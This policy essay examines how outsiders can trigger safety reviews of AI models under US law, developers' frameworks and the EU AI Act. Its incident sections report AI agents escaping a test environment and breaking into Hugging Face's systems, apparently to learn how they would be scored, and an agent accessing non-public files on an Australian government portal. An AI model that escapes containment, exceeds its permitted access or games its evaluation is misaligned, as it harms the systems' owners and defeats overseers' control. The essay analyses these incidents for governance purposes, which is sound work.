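# How outside parties can open AI safety reviews when the developer or regulator controls the trigger

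## What it means to open a safety review, and who can do it

A safety review is an organised examination of whether a product, plant or activity is safe enough to begin or continue. Drug regulators review medicines, nuclear regulators review reactors, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test their own models for dangerous capabilities, largely under rules they wrote themselves. Every review has a trigger, the act or event that formally starts it. Some triggers are nearly automatic, as when a manufacturer applies for a licence and the examination follows. Others depend on someone's decision, and whoever makes it is the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may be a regulator or a governing board, but in AI it is often the developer whose model would be reviewed.

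An outside party is anyone other than the developer or the gatekeeper, such as a university lab, a competitor, a campaign group, or a nurse who has seen a diagnostic tool fail. Outside parties sometimes learn of a danger early, and they can respond in four different ways.

They can report a concern, which means handing over information and hoping. The recipient may owe them an acknowledgement, or nothing at all. They can use standing to trigger, if the law gives them any: the entitlement to file a request that the gatekeeper must at least consider. The usual vehicle is a petition, a formal request that the recipient has a legal duty to handle in a set way. They can take part in a review that is already open, by sending evidence or speaking at a hearing, which is worth a good deal once a review exists and nothing before then. And they can sue over harm, usually after the damage and usually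 against whoever caused it. Getting into court takes standing to sue, a separate entitlement with its own conditions, and a person can easily have standing to trigger without it. (American lawyers use "third-party standing" for something else again, a doctrine that lets a narrow class of litigants assert other people's legal rights, which is the sense it has in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).)

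### From request to review

A request usually goes through six steps before a review opens: filing, admissibility, a threshold test, a decision, reasons and an appeal. A gatekeeper can stop it at any of them. Suppose a country has an AI Safety Office that can order a review of any model in public use. An association of hospital pharmacists writes to the Office because a popular model keeps giving wrong doses for children.

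The Office can reject the letter at filing because the form requires the model's exact version number, which only the developer knows. If the association gets past that, the Office can find the request inadmissible on the ground that dosing is a matter for the medicines regulator. The request must then pass the threshold test, which sets what it must show before a review opens. The Office wants evidence of a "systematic" fault, but the pharmacists have eleven cases and no access to the model's logs. A threshold test is supposed to require less than the review itself will have to establish. If the Office demands proof of danger before it opens a review, the pharmacists must in effect carry out the review themselves to get one.

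Suppose they pass anyway. Under the statute, the Office "may" open a review, but it declines because its three reviewers are busy, even though nobody in authority has found the model safe. The Office's letter has only one line of explanation, so the pharmacists can't tell whether more cases would help. Any appeal would go to the head of the same Office.

The Office can also choose not to answer, and legal systems differ sharply on what happens then. In the simplest arrangement, nothing happens. In 1997 a coalition of environmental groups petitioned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consult formally with the federal fisheries service about hydropower dams and threatened fish in the Snake River basin. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2004) recorded that the petition had gone unanswered for more than six years when two of the groups asked a federal appeals court for a writ of mandamus,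 an order that makes an official perform a duty.

A statute can instead set a lapse time, a period after which the gatekeeper's silence has a legal consequence. One possible consequence is deemed denial, in which the law treats the silence as a refusal. This can help the petitioner, who can usually challenge a refusal in court but often can't challenge a failure to respond. The other is a default start, in which the review goes ahead unless the gatekeeper acts in time to stop it. A default start puts the burden of acting on the gatekeeper, while deemed denial still leaves the petitioner to find a lawyer, money and a court willing to hear the case.

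### The American baseline: an agency may decline

The United States has a general rule for refusals of this kind, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about lethal injection. A legislature that wants a different result has to override that rule.

Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the drugs the states planned to use to execute them. They argued that the FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes, but nobody had tested them for executions, and they might not cause a quick and painless death if untrained people administered them. They asked for warnings on the labels, letters to manufacturers and prison administrators, seizure of the drugs from prisons, and a recommendation to prosecute anyone who knowingly supplied them for executions. The FDA Commissioner refused because he thought the agency's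 jurisdiction was unclear. He added that he would refuse even if it were clear, since the agency generally intervened in this area only when there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. An appeals court found the refusal irrational and sent the case back for the FDA to act, but all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision.

The legal question was only whether courts could review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies work, lets people harmed by an agency's action or failure to act seek review in court. It makes an exception for action "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, read the exception as covering statutes so open-ended that a judge has no meaningful standard to apply. The exception rarely applies to other agency decisions, but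 he held that courts should presume it applies when an agency refuses to enforce.

He gave several reasons. An agency deciding whether to act must judge whether anyone has broken the law, whether its money is better spent elsewhere, whether it is likely to win, and whether the case fits its wider policies, and it knows these things better than a court. An agency that declines to act coerces nobody, and it generally leaves a court without the definite action to examine that enforcement would provide. The choice also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive branch. The Court's conclusion expressly covers refusals to open investigations as well as refusals to punish, so it applies when an agency refuses a request for a safety review.

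The presumption does not hold where Congress has supplied guidelines for the agency to follow. Rehnquist's example was a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) had allowed a court to review the Secretary's refusal to sue. The food and drug statute, by contrast, only *authorised* examinations and investigations. The prisoners also cited a policy statement in which the FDA described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court rejected that argument because the language was vague, the statement accompanied a rule the agency never adopted, and a rule actually in force reserved the agency's discretion. Similar reasoning could defeat an attempt to hold a regulator to a published promise to investigate dangerous AI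 models.

The Court did not decide whether judges may review a refusal that rests only on an agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction, or a general policy of inaction so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties. It also left open refusals that violate constitutional rights and refusals to make rules. Justice Brennan, concurring, added cases where an agency refuses to enforce its own valid regulation or holds back enforcement in return for a bribe. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, collected grounds on which courts may still review a failure to enforce, and the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* likewise stresses that the presumption against review can be rebutted. Still, an appeals court relied on that presumption to dismiss a challenge to the nuclear regulator's refusal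 to take enforcement action, according to a Justice Department brief.

Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected nearly all of the majority's reasoning. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring to any agency that was honestly choosing among priorities. He thought the FDA easily met that test because around 200 people were affected and the states closely controlled the drugs. But the majority's rule equally protects a refusal from review if the agency's claim of limited resources is a sham, if it acted out of spite, or if nobody read the request. Marshall also rejected the majority's comparison with prosecutors. A prosecution punishes something that has already happened, whereas people who ask a regulator to act on an unsafe drug or nuclear plant are trying to prevent an injury. That distinction seems right, and it applies even more clearly to safety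 reviews than to the enforcement the prisoners wanted, but it is still not the law.

### Delay

An agency that never answers is in a somewhat weaker position than one that refuses. The APA requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and courts to compel action "unreasonably delayed". Most courts assess whether a delay is unreasonable using six factors that Judge Harry Edwards set out in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC, 1984).

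Consumer groups had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1979 to decide whether the telephone company AT&T had earned more than its permitted return the year before, and to order appropriate relief for customers if it had. The FCC gathered comments by the end of that year and then did nothing for almost five years, missing dates it had given a congressional committee chairman along the way. Edwards drew the following guidance out of earlier cases, conceding that it was "hardly ironclad" and sometimes vague:

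1. A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency takes.
2. If Congress has set a timetable, or indicated the speed it expects, that may give the rule its content.
3. Delay that might be reasonable in economic regulation is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider what hurrying this matter would do to work of higher or competing priority.
5. It should weigh the nature and extent of the interests that the delay harms.
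6. It need not find any impropriety behind the delay to call it unreasonable.

A petitioner worried about a dangerous AI model would rely on the factor about health and welfare. The agency would cite competing priorities, and without a statutory deadline it wins more often than one might hope. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* explains that courts defer more when Congress has set no deadline, but will step in once delay becomes egregious. The legal text *Agency Delay* says that even decades of delay may count as reasonable if an agency lacks the resources to act, and that the only promising remedies are for Congress to assign fewer tasks, require less procedure or provide more money.

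Even a successful suit over agency delay wins only a modest remedy. In TRAC itself, the court did not decide whether five years was too long. Because the FCC promised to act, the court kept jurisdiction over the case, asked for target dates within 30 days and required progress reports every 60 days after that. Such an order speeds up the agency's answer but doesn't determine it, and where *Chaney* applies, the answer can be a refusal that no court will review.

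Dissatisfaction with the test is growing. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call its six factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and propose a more structured analysis of agency operations and congressional deadlines. In a petition to the Supreme Court, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) asks whether judges should drop the factors and apply the APA's text as written, and whether a delay claim survives if the government acts while the case is on appeal.

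### Who may go to court

All of this assumes that a federal court will hear the plaintiff. The Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court has derived three conditions for standing to sue from that phrase. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete and personal injury; the challenged conduct must have caused it; and a favourable judgment must be likely to redress it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), Justice Scalia added that "much more is needed" to establish standing when the complaint concerns the government's regulation of somebody else. An outsider who wants a review of a company's product is nearly always in that position.

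*Lujan* concerned a kind of safety review. Federal agencies must consult the Secretary of the Interior, or in some cases the Secretary of Commerce, about whether projects they fund endanger protected species, and a 1986 rule dropped the requirement for projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued, relying on the travels of two members. One had been to Egypt and hoped to go back and see a Nile crocodile. The other had visited the site of a development project in Sri Lanka, where elephants and leopards live, and meant to return, but when lawyers asked her for a date, she could say only that it would not be the following year. The Court held that such "some day" intentions show no imminent injury. Four justices also doubted that winning would help, since the agencies funding the projects were not parties to the suit and the American share of the Sri Lankan funding was under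 10%. The statute allowed "any person" to sue, but the majority held that such a clause cannot replace a concrete injury.

*Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* shows even more clearly that people who can trigger a review may be unable to sue. Opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone had twice petitioned the FDA, in 2002 to withdraw its approval and in 2019 to restore restrictions relaxed in 2016. The FDA considered and denied both petitions. Doctors and medical associations sued in 2022, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that looser rules would send them more patients with complications. Justice Kavanaugh rejected this argument because the same logic would let an emergency doctor sue over a higher speed limit. The associations also said they had spent heavily on studies and on drafting petitions, but he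 replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The possibility that nobody else could sue did not give them standing either, and objectors could still take their concerns to the FDA and Congress.

These rulings don't prevent Congress from letting anyone petition an agency about an AI model, but they limit who can challenge a refusal in federal court. A scientist who fears that a model will help a stranger build a weapon has a very weak case for standing, because the harm is uncertain, falls on everyone, and depends on what the stranger chooses to do. A rival company that loses sales because the regulator went easy on the developer might have a stronger case, even though its injury is commercial, since the Court has long recognised economic injuries to competitors. Congress can give some refused petitioners a route to court, as it did for toxic chemicals, but they must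 still have an injury that qualifies for standing.

### Should the gatekeeper have the choice?

The best argument for letting a regulator choose which reviews to open is that it has limited staff. In August 2001 ten groups seeking federal recognition as Indian tribes were waiting for the Bureau of Indian Affairs to begin active consideration of their petitions, and six had waited at least five years. Congress's audit office estimated that clearing all such petitions could take 15 years, a figure the D.C. Circuit (2003) cited in a suit by one of the tribes. A judge who orders one petition moved to the front of the queue delays the others, even though those petitioners are not in court. Safety reviews of AI models need scarce specialists, and if anyone could start one, the concerns of the best-organised groups could easily fill the specialists' time. A regulator that can decline requests can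 assign them where the danger looks greatest.

But gatekeepers have interests of their own. A developer that decides whether to review its own model bears the cost of the review and of any delay to a release, while much of the harm from skipping it may fall on others. For regulators, Sant'Ambrogio (2012) discusses presidential priorities, congressional capture (lawmakers bending an agency to favoured interests) and mismanagement in connection with agency delay. Marshall worried in *Chaney* that discretion can hide laziness, corruption and incompetence, because from the outside they all look like a decision to do something else. Inaction also benefits some parties. Edwards observed that while the FCC failed to act on the AT&T complaint, the allegedly excessive returns in effect became the accepted ones. A model that stays on the market while a request for review goes unanswered is in much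 the same position.

The case for discretion is weaker for a private developer than for a public agency. Rehnquist was defending an agency that sets priorities across a whole field and answers to Congress and the President. A developer can also plead limited staff and superior expertise, often truthfully, since it knows its model better than anyone. But it is choosing among its own priorities, and the reasoning in *Chaney* gives the public no reason to defer to those. Even for regulators, the argument from scarce resources goes only as far as Marshall took it. An agency may turn down a request because other dangers are worse, but scarce resources don't justify refusing to say which dangers those are.

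## AI developers' own frameworks: reviews that start when the developer decides

Much of the safety review of advanced AI models happens under a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The details vary, but reviews generally start the same way. The developer picks the dangers it will track and sets a capability threshold for each, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It tests its new models, judges from the results whether one has crossed a threshold, and decides what to do about it. The hospital pharmacists in the earlier example would have no form for requesting a review.

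### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or severely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework does not cover wrong doses for children.

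Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

The process starts when OpenAI plans to deploy a model that might plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework applies. Staff run automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance, and report the results to the group. After weighing the results with other evidence, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which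 may include laboratory studies or outside testers. It also assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

Much depends on the group's judgment, as OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It was up to OpenAI to decide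 whether the duty to halt development already applied during the 25 days in between. To its credit, OpenAI published both conclusions, but a less candid company could have applied the same rules and reported only the second.

Outsiders take part by invitation. OpenAI brings in independent testers if suitable ones are available and it decides that a deployment warrants them, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release. Employees have a stronger position because any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate appropriately.

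The best chance anyone else has of opening a review is OpenAI's promise to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. A university researcher could supply such evidence, but OpenAI judges whether it is reasonable and doesn't have to reply. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Under its incident response plan, user feedback can flag a possible incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This gives users a useful way to report concerns, but no right to trigger a review.

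OpenAI can also change the triggers. It said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could give outsiders a right to request a review, but OpenAI could later withdraw that right.

### Anthropic's reports and its trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of judging that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether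 a Risk Report is adequate and whether development and deployment may continue.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. It is met only if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judges whether a model qualifies, and it has acknowledged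 that such judgments have become hard. When it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is an improvement because trustees with doubts no longer have to persuade the chief executive. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, it relies on the company for its briefings, and the review it requests may be private. Outsiders who want a review can write to a trustee, but they have no guarantee that the trust will request one.

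The reviewers also start late. They receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and says it will try to move this review earlier. The reviewers see almost everything, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

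Anthropic's employees can do more to start an inquiry than any outsider can. They may report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company commits to investigate promptly and document what it finds. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, which gives them information to base a complaint on. An outside researcher with equally good evidence isn't entitled to an investigation. Anthropic itself says in the policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

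### Reviewers the developer hires

A developer might also fail to follow its own framework, and outsiders would struggle to find out. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party check whether the developer is following it. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company with weak rules could easily pass a compliance review.

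The paper compares accounting, consulting, law, security and AI audit firms, and specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The specialists understand the models but have never done a compliance review, while the big accounting firms have done compliance reviews but lack expertise in the models. The paper therefore suggests combining them. A reviewer could start with organisation charts and published policies, then add internal reports and staff interviews. The most thorough review would also cover the company's code and monitoring systems. Reviews could take place when the company chooses, at fixed intervals, or after particular events. The paper's minimal version is an occasional review that delays nothing, while its more ambitious versions are yearly and hold up certain actions until the company complies in key areas.

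The proposal concerns voluntary reviews, so the company commissions the review in every version. Anthropic has adopted a similar arrangement, commissioning a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may be generous because they want to keep large clients, and that employees may hold back what they know for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. Giving reviewers access also creates security risks. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

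Many frameworks say that the company "may" consult experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with commitments to act if a stated condition is met. This is their most useful suggestion for outsiders, who can show that a condition has been met but can't do much with "may". A developer could make a credible outside complaint one of those conditions.

### Hugging Face: the victim noticed

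Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

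Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had been doing and why. Without a legal order, an outside investigator needed OpenAI's permission to see them. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. An investigator could hardly have established this from Hugging Face's evidence alone.

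Those findings are valuable, and METR didn't soften them to spare OpenAI. But investigators who reach independent conclusions can still depend on the developer for access. METR's investigation, which it called "brief", covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. A developer that controls access can let investigators study its agents but not its managers' decisions. Hugging Face had an obvious interest in the scope of the inquiry, but nothing in OpenAI's framework entitled it to set the questions or choose who would answer them.

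Publicity did allow others to act. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe into the breach, Axios reported. OpenAI also responded on its own initiative. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. It also began searching its older records for similar incidents.

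### The Medicare portal: the victim did not know

That search found that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to public and non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. By then, at least ten weeks had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks.

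Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI had delivered the news. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, accepted that the company should have been much faster. He said the search had involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. That may well explain why OpenAI took until August to find the breach, but not the wait after that.

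An affected party can't ask for a review if it doesn't know it was affected. Even a right to trigger a review with a low threshold test, a short lapse time and a default start would have been no use to Australia until 10 September, when it learned of the breach. Australia learned of it only because a different victim had noticed a different attack, which led OpenAI to search its records. A right to trigger a review therefore needs a duty to notify alongside it, at least for harms that the victim can't easily detect.

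OpenAI now promises to alert affected organisations immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred. This is another threshold that the developer applies to itself, because OpenAI judges when it is confident. It has not committed to a deadline, though Lehane said that governments should set their own and that the company supports legislation on reporting. Timing is difficult, as Lehane pointed out, because some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything and others want to know at once. An early warning marked as provisional, with the analysis to follow, would serve most of them. False alarms would waste some officials' time, but a government that isn't told about an incident can't protect its systems or ask questions.

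OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether to be named publicly. If they decline, it publishes a general account of what happened. This spares the organisations embarrassment, but people whose records they hold might read about a breach without learning that it affected them.

On 16 September OpenAI went further with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. The company published six such cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) add in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. These disclosures give outsiders more to act on, but because the process is voluntary, OpenAI still chooses which cases they see.

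### Evaluators in the building and audits on a calendar

One way around the problem is to place independent people where they can see incidents directly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records in August could have known about the Medicare breach weeks before the Australian government did.

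That could have helped Australia only if the evaluator had been free to choose what to examine and to warn a regulator or a victim without the company's consent. If the company could end the posting at will, the evaluator would have the same reason to be agreeable as an auditor afraid of losing a client, and would probably have closer ties to the staff. An evaluator who may only advise the company is useful to it, but doesn't make it any easier for outsiders to start a review.

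Governments have also been seeking access. The Straits Times reports that the United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before release. In October Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but it does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

Audits on a fixed schedule, which Illinois's SB 315 provides for from 2028, also avoid the need for a request. They begin even if nobody outside the company suspects anything. For breaches like the one in Australia, they could work better than a petition, provided the auditor can read the developer's incident records and the victims learn what the auditor finds.

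A calendar set by law is also harder for a developer to change. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. In its revised policy, it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The change may have been sensible, but a company bound by statute would have had to persuade legislators to make it.

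Still, a scheduled audit can come long after the event that calls for it. If an auditor had finished a yearly audit in May 2026, the June breach could have gone unexamined for most of another year. The rules can also change several times between audits. Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so an auditor checking its compliance throughout that year would need at least six versions. And if the auditor measures a developer only against its own framework, the developer still decides which dangers the audit covers. Pharmacists who find eleven dosing errors in February would have to wait for the next audit, which might not cover dosing errors.

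## The European Union's AI Act: expert alerts and limited complaints

In the European Union, pharmacists who found dosing errors could report them to a public authority, because the EU's AI Act lets anyone complain about an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has also had the power, through its AI Office, to investigate and fine the companies behind the most advanced models. A regulator rather than the developer therefore decides whether to open a review, which removes the worst conflict of interest. But the right to complain is limited, and the public has the least access when the concern is about the models themselves.

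The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build on. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Articles 53 to 55 set out the main duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these companies must prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A safety review would mostly concern these additional duties.

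### Who can ask for what

Outsiders and insiders have four formal routes to the AI Office:

| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Time for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint (Article 85) | Anyone, under their own name | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | None stated |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models, under their own name | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | None stated |
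| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the Act's scientific panel | Models that may pose a risk at EU level or meet the test for systemic risk | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to an AI company, anonymously if they wish | Violations by suppliers of models, or of systems that the AI Office supervises | Feedback in three months, exceptionally six |

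Article 85 has the widest wording. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces its text, which allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products on sale obey the law. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that this includes public interest organisations. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, which is a weaker duty than having to open a case.

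The AI Office has authority over only some systems. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office supervises most systems that run on a model from the same company, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about OpenAI's own chatbot would go to the office, while a complaint about a hospital tool that another firm built on OpenAI's model would generally go to a national authority. The pharmacists would also have to name a rule that the chatbot had broken, and the Act has no general rule against wrong answers.

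On its page for the public complaints tool, the European Commission tells people not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A citizen who believes that a developer skipped its risk assessment therefore cannot use it to report this. The exclusion is open to argument, because Article 85 covers any infringement of the Act. The Commission could reply that the article directs complaints to market surveillance authorities, whereas the Commission enforces the rules on models.

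Companies that build on a model can complain about those articles, but they have reasons to hesitate. They must explain why they qualify, set out the facts and give their names. PPC Land notes that the accused developer can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission retains personal data from the file for ten years after closing the case. A start-up that complained would be accusing a supplier it depends on. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that a well-supported complaint could give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry, but the Office wouldn't have to open one.

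Insiders get the clearest promises about how their reports will be handled. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* lists engineers, contractors and compliance staff among the possible users of the whistleblower tool. The AI Office is to confirm receipt within seven working days and say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar advantage over outsiders under those companies' own policies.

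### A company attacked by somebody else's model

Suppose a European firm that stores medical scans finds that an AI agent has broken into its servers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The firm learns which developer's model was behind the attack and suspects that the developer hadn't properly assessed the risk. That would breach Article 55, so the firm can't use the public tool. It can't use the downstream channel either, because it sells no AI product. Although the firm has suffered the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent, it has no formal right to ask for a review of the model.

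The answer might change if the firm also sold a chatbot built on a different developer's model. The Act's definition of a downstream provider, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, covers any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. Article 89(2), as published on ai-act-law.eu, gives such providers a right to allege an infringement and does not expressly require that the accused be their own supplier. However, PPC Land describes the channel as one for complaints about the models on which the complainants' products are built, and the AI Office may well read it that way. Allowing complaints about any developer would help some victims, though it would be odd for their rights to depend on selling an unrelated chatbot.

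Complaints face a further difficulty if the model was still in testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, a complaint could be ruled inadmissible even if the victim had a channel for it.

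The firm can still write to the AI Office informally. It can also ask its national authority to request, under Article 88, that the Commission exercise its powers over models. Or it can try to persuade the scientific panel, whose members' names are public.

### How an alert becomes an investigation

The scientific panel consists of 60 experts whom the Commission appoints for two-year terms. They may not work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence. Under *Article 90*, as the European Commission publishes it, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51, which would place it under stricter rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent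 Experts* (2026), a model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

"Reason to suspect" is a suitably low threshold, but the words "at Union level" are more restrictive. A break-in at one firm might not meet that requirement unless the panel could argue that the same model threatened others.

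The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rest of the procedure. Members may prepare an alert at any time on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requested. If three members want evidence from people outside the panel, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing, whose conclusions become public. A hearing is the best opportunity for the firm concerned to put its case, but the firm has no right to one, and the AI Office helps to run the secretariat.

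A simple majority of all the members, 31 out of 60, must vote to issue the alert. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's rules treat silence as consent. The Commission justifies this requirement by the consequences an alert could have for the developer. The requirement should prevent alerts based only on one expert's grudge or pet theory, but it also means that 20 specialists who understand a danger well could fail to persuade enough colleagues from other fields.

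The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface, giving the developer's point of contact, the facts, its reasons and anything else it considers relevant. The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks of receiving the complete version. But the Office may demand more information at any point before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies that information. The implementing regulation does not limit how many times the Office may do this.

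Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, and on 14 March the AI Office asks for records of the model's behaviour during testing. Only the developer has these records, and the panel has no power to demand them. It would have to ask the AI Office to ask the Commission to obtain them, and the two weeks cannot start until the panel has them. Officials who wanted more time could use this circular process to delay, though those acting in good faith would avoid it.

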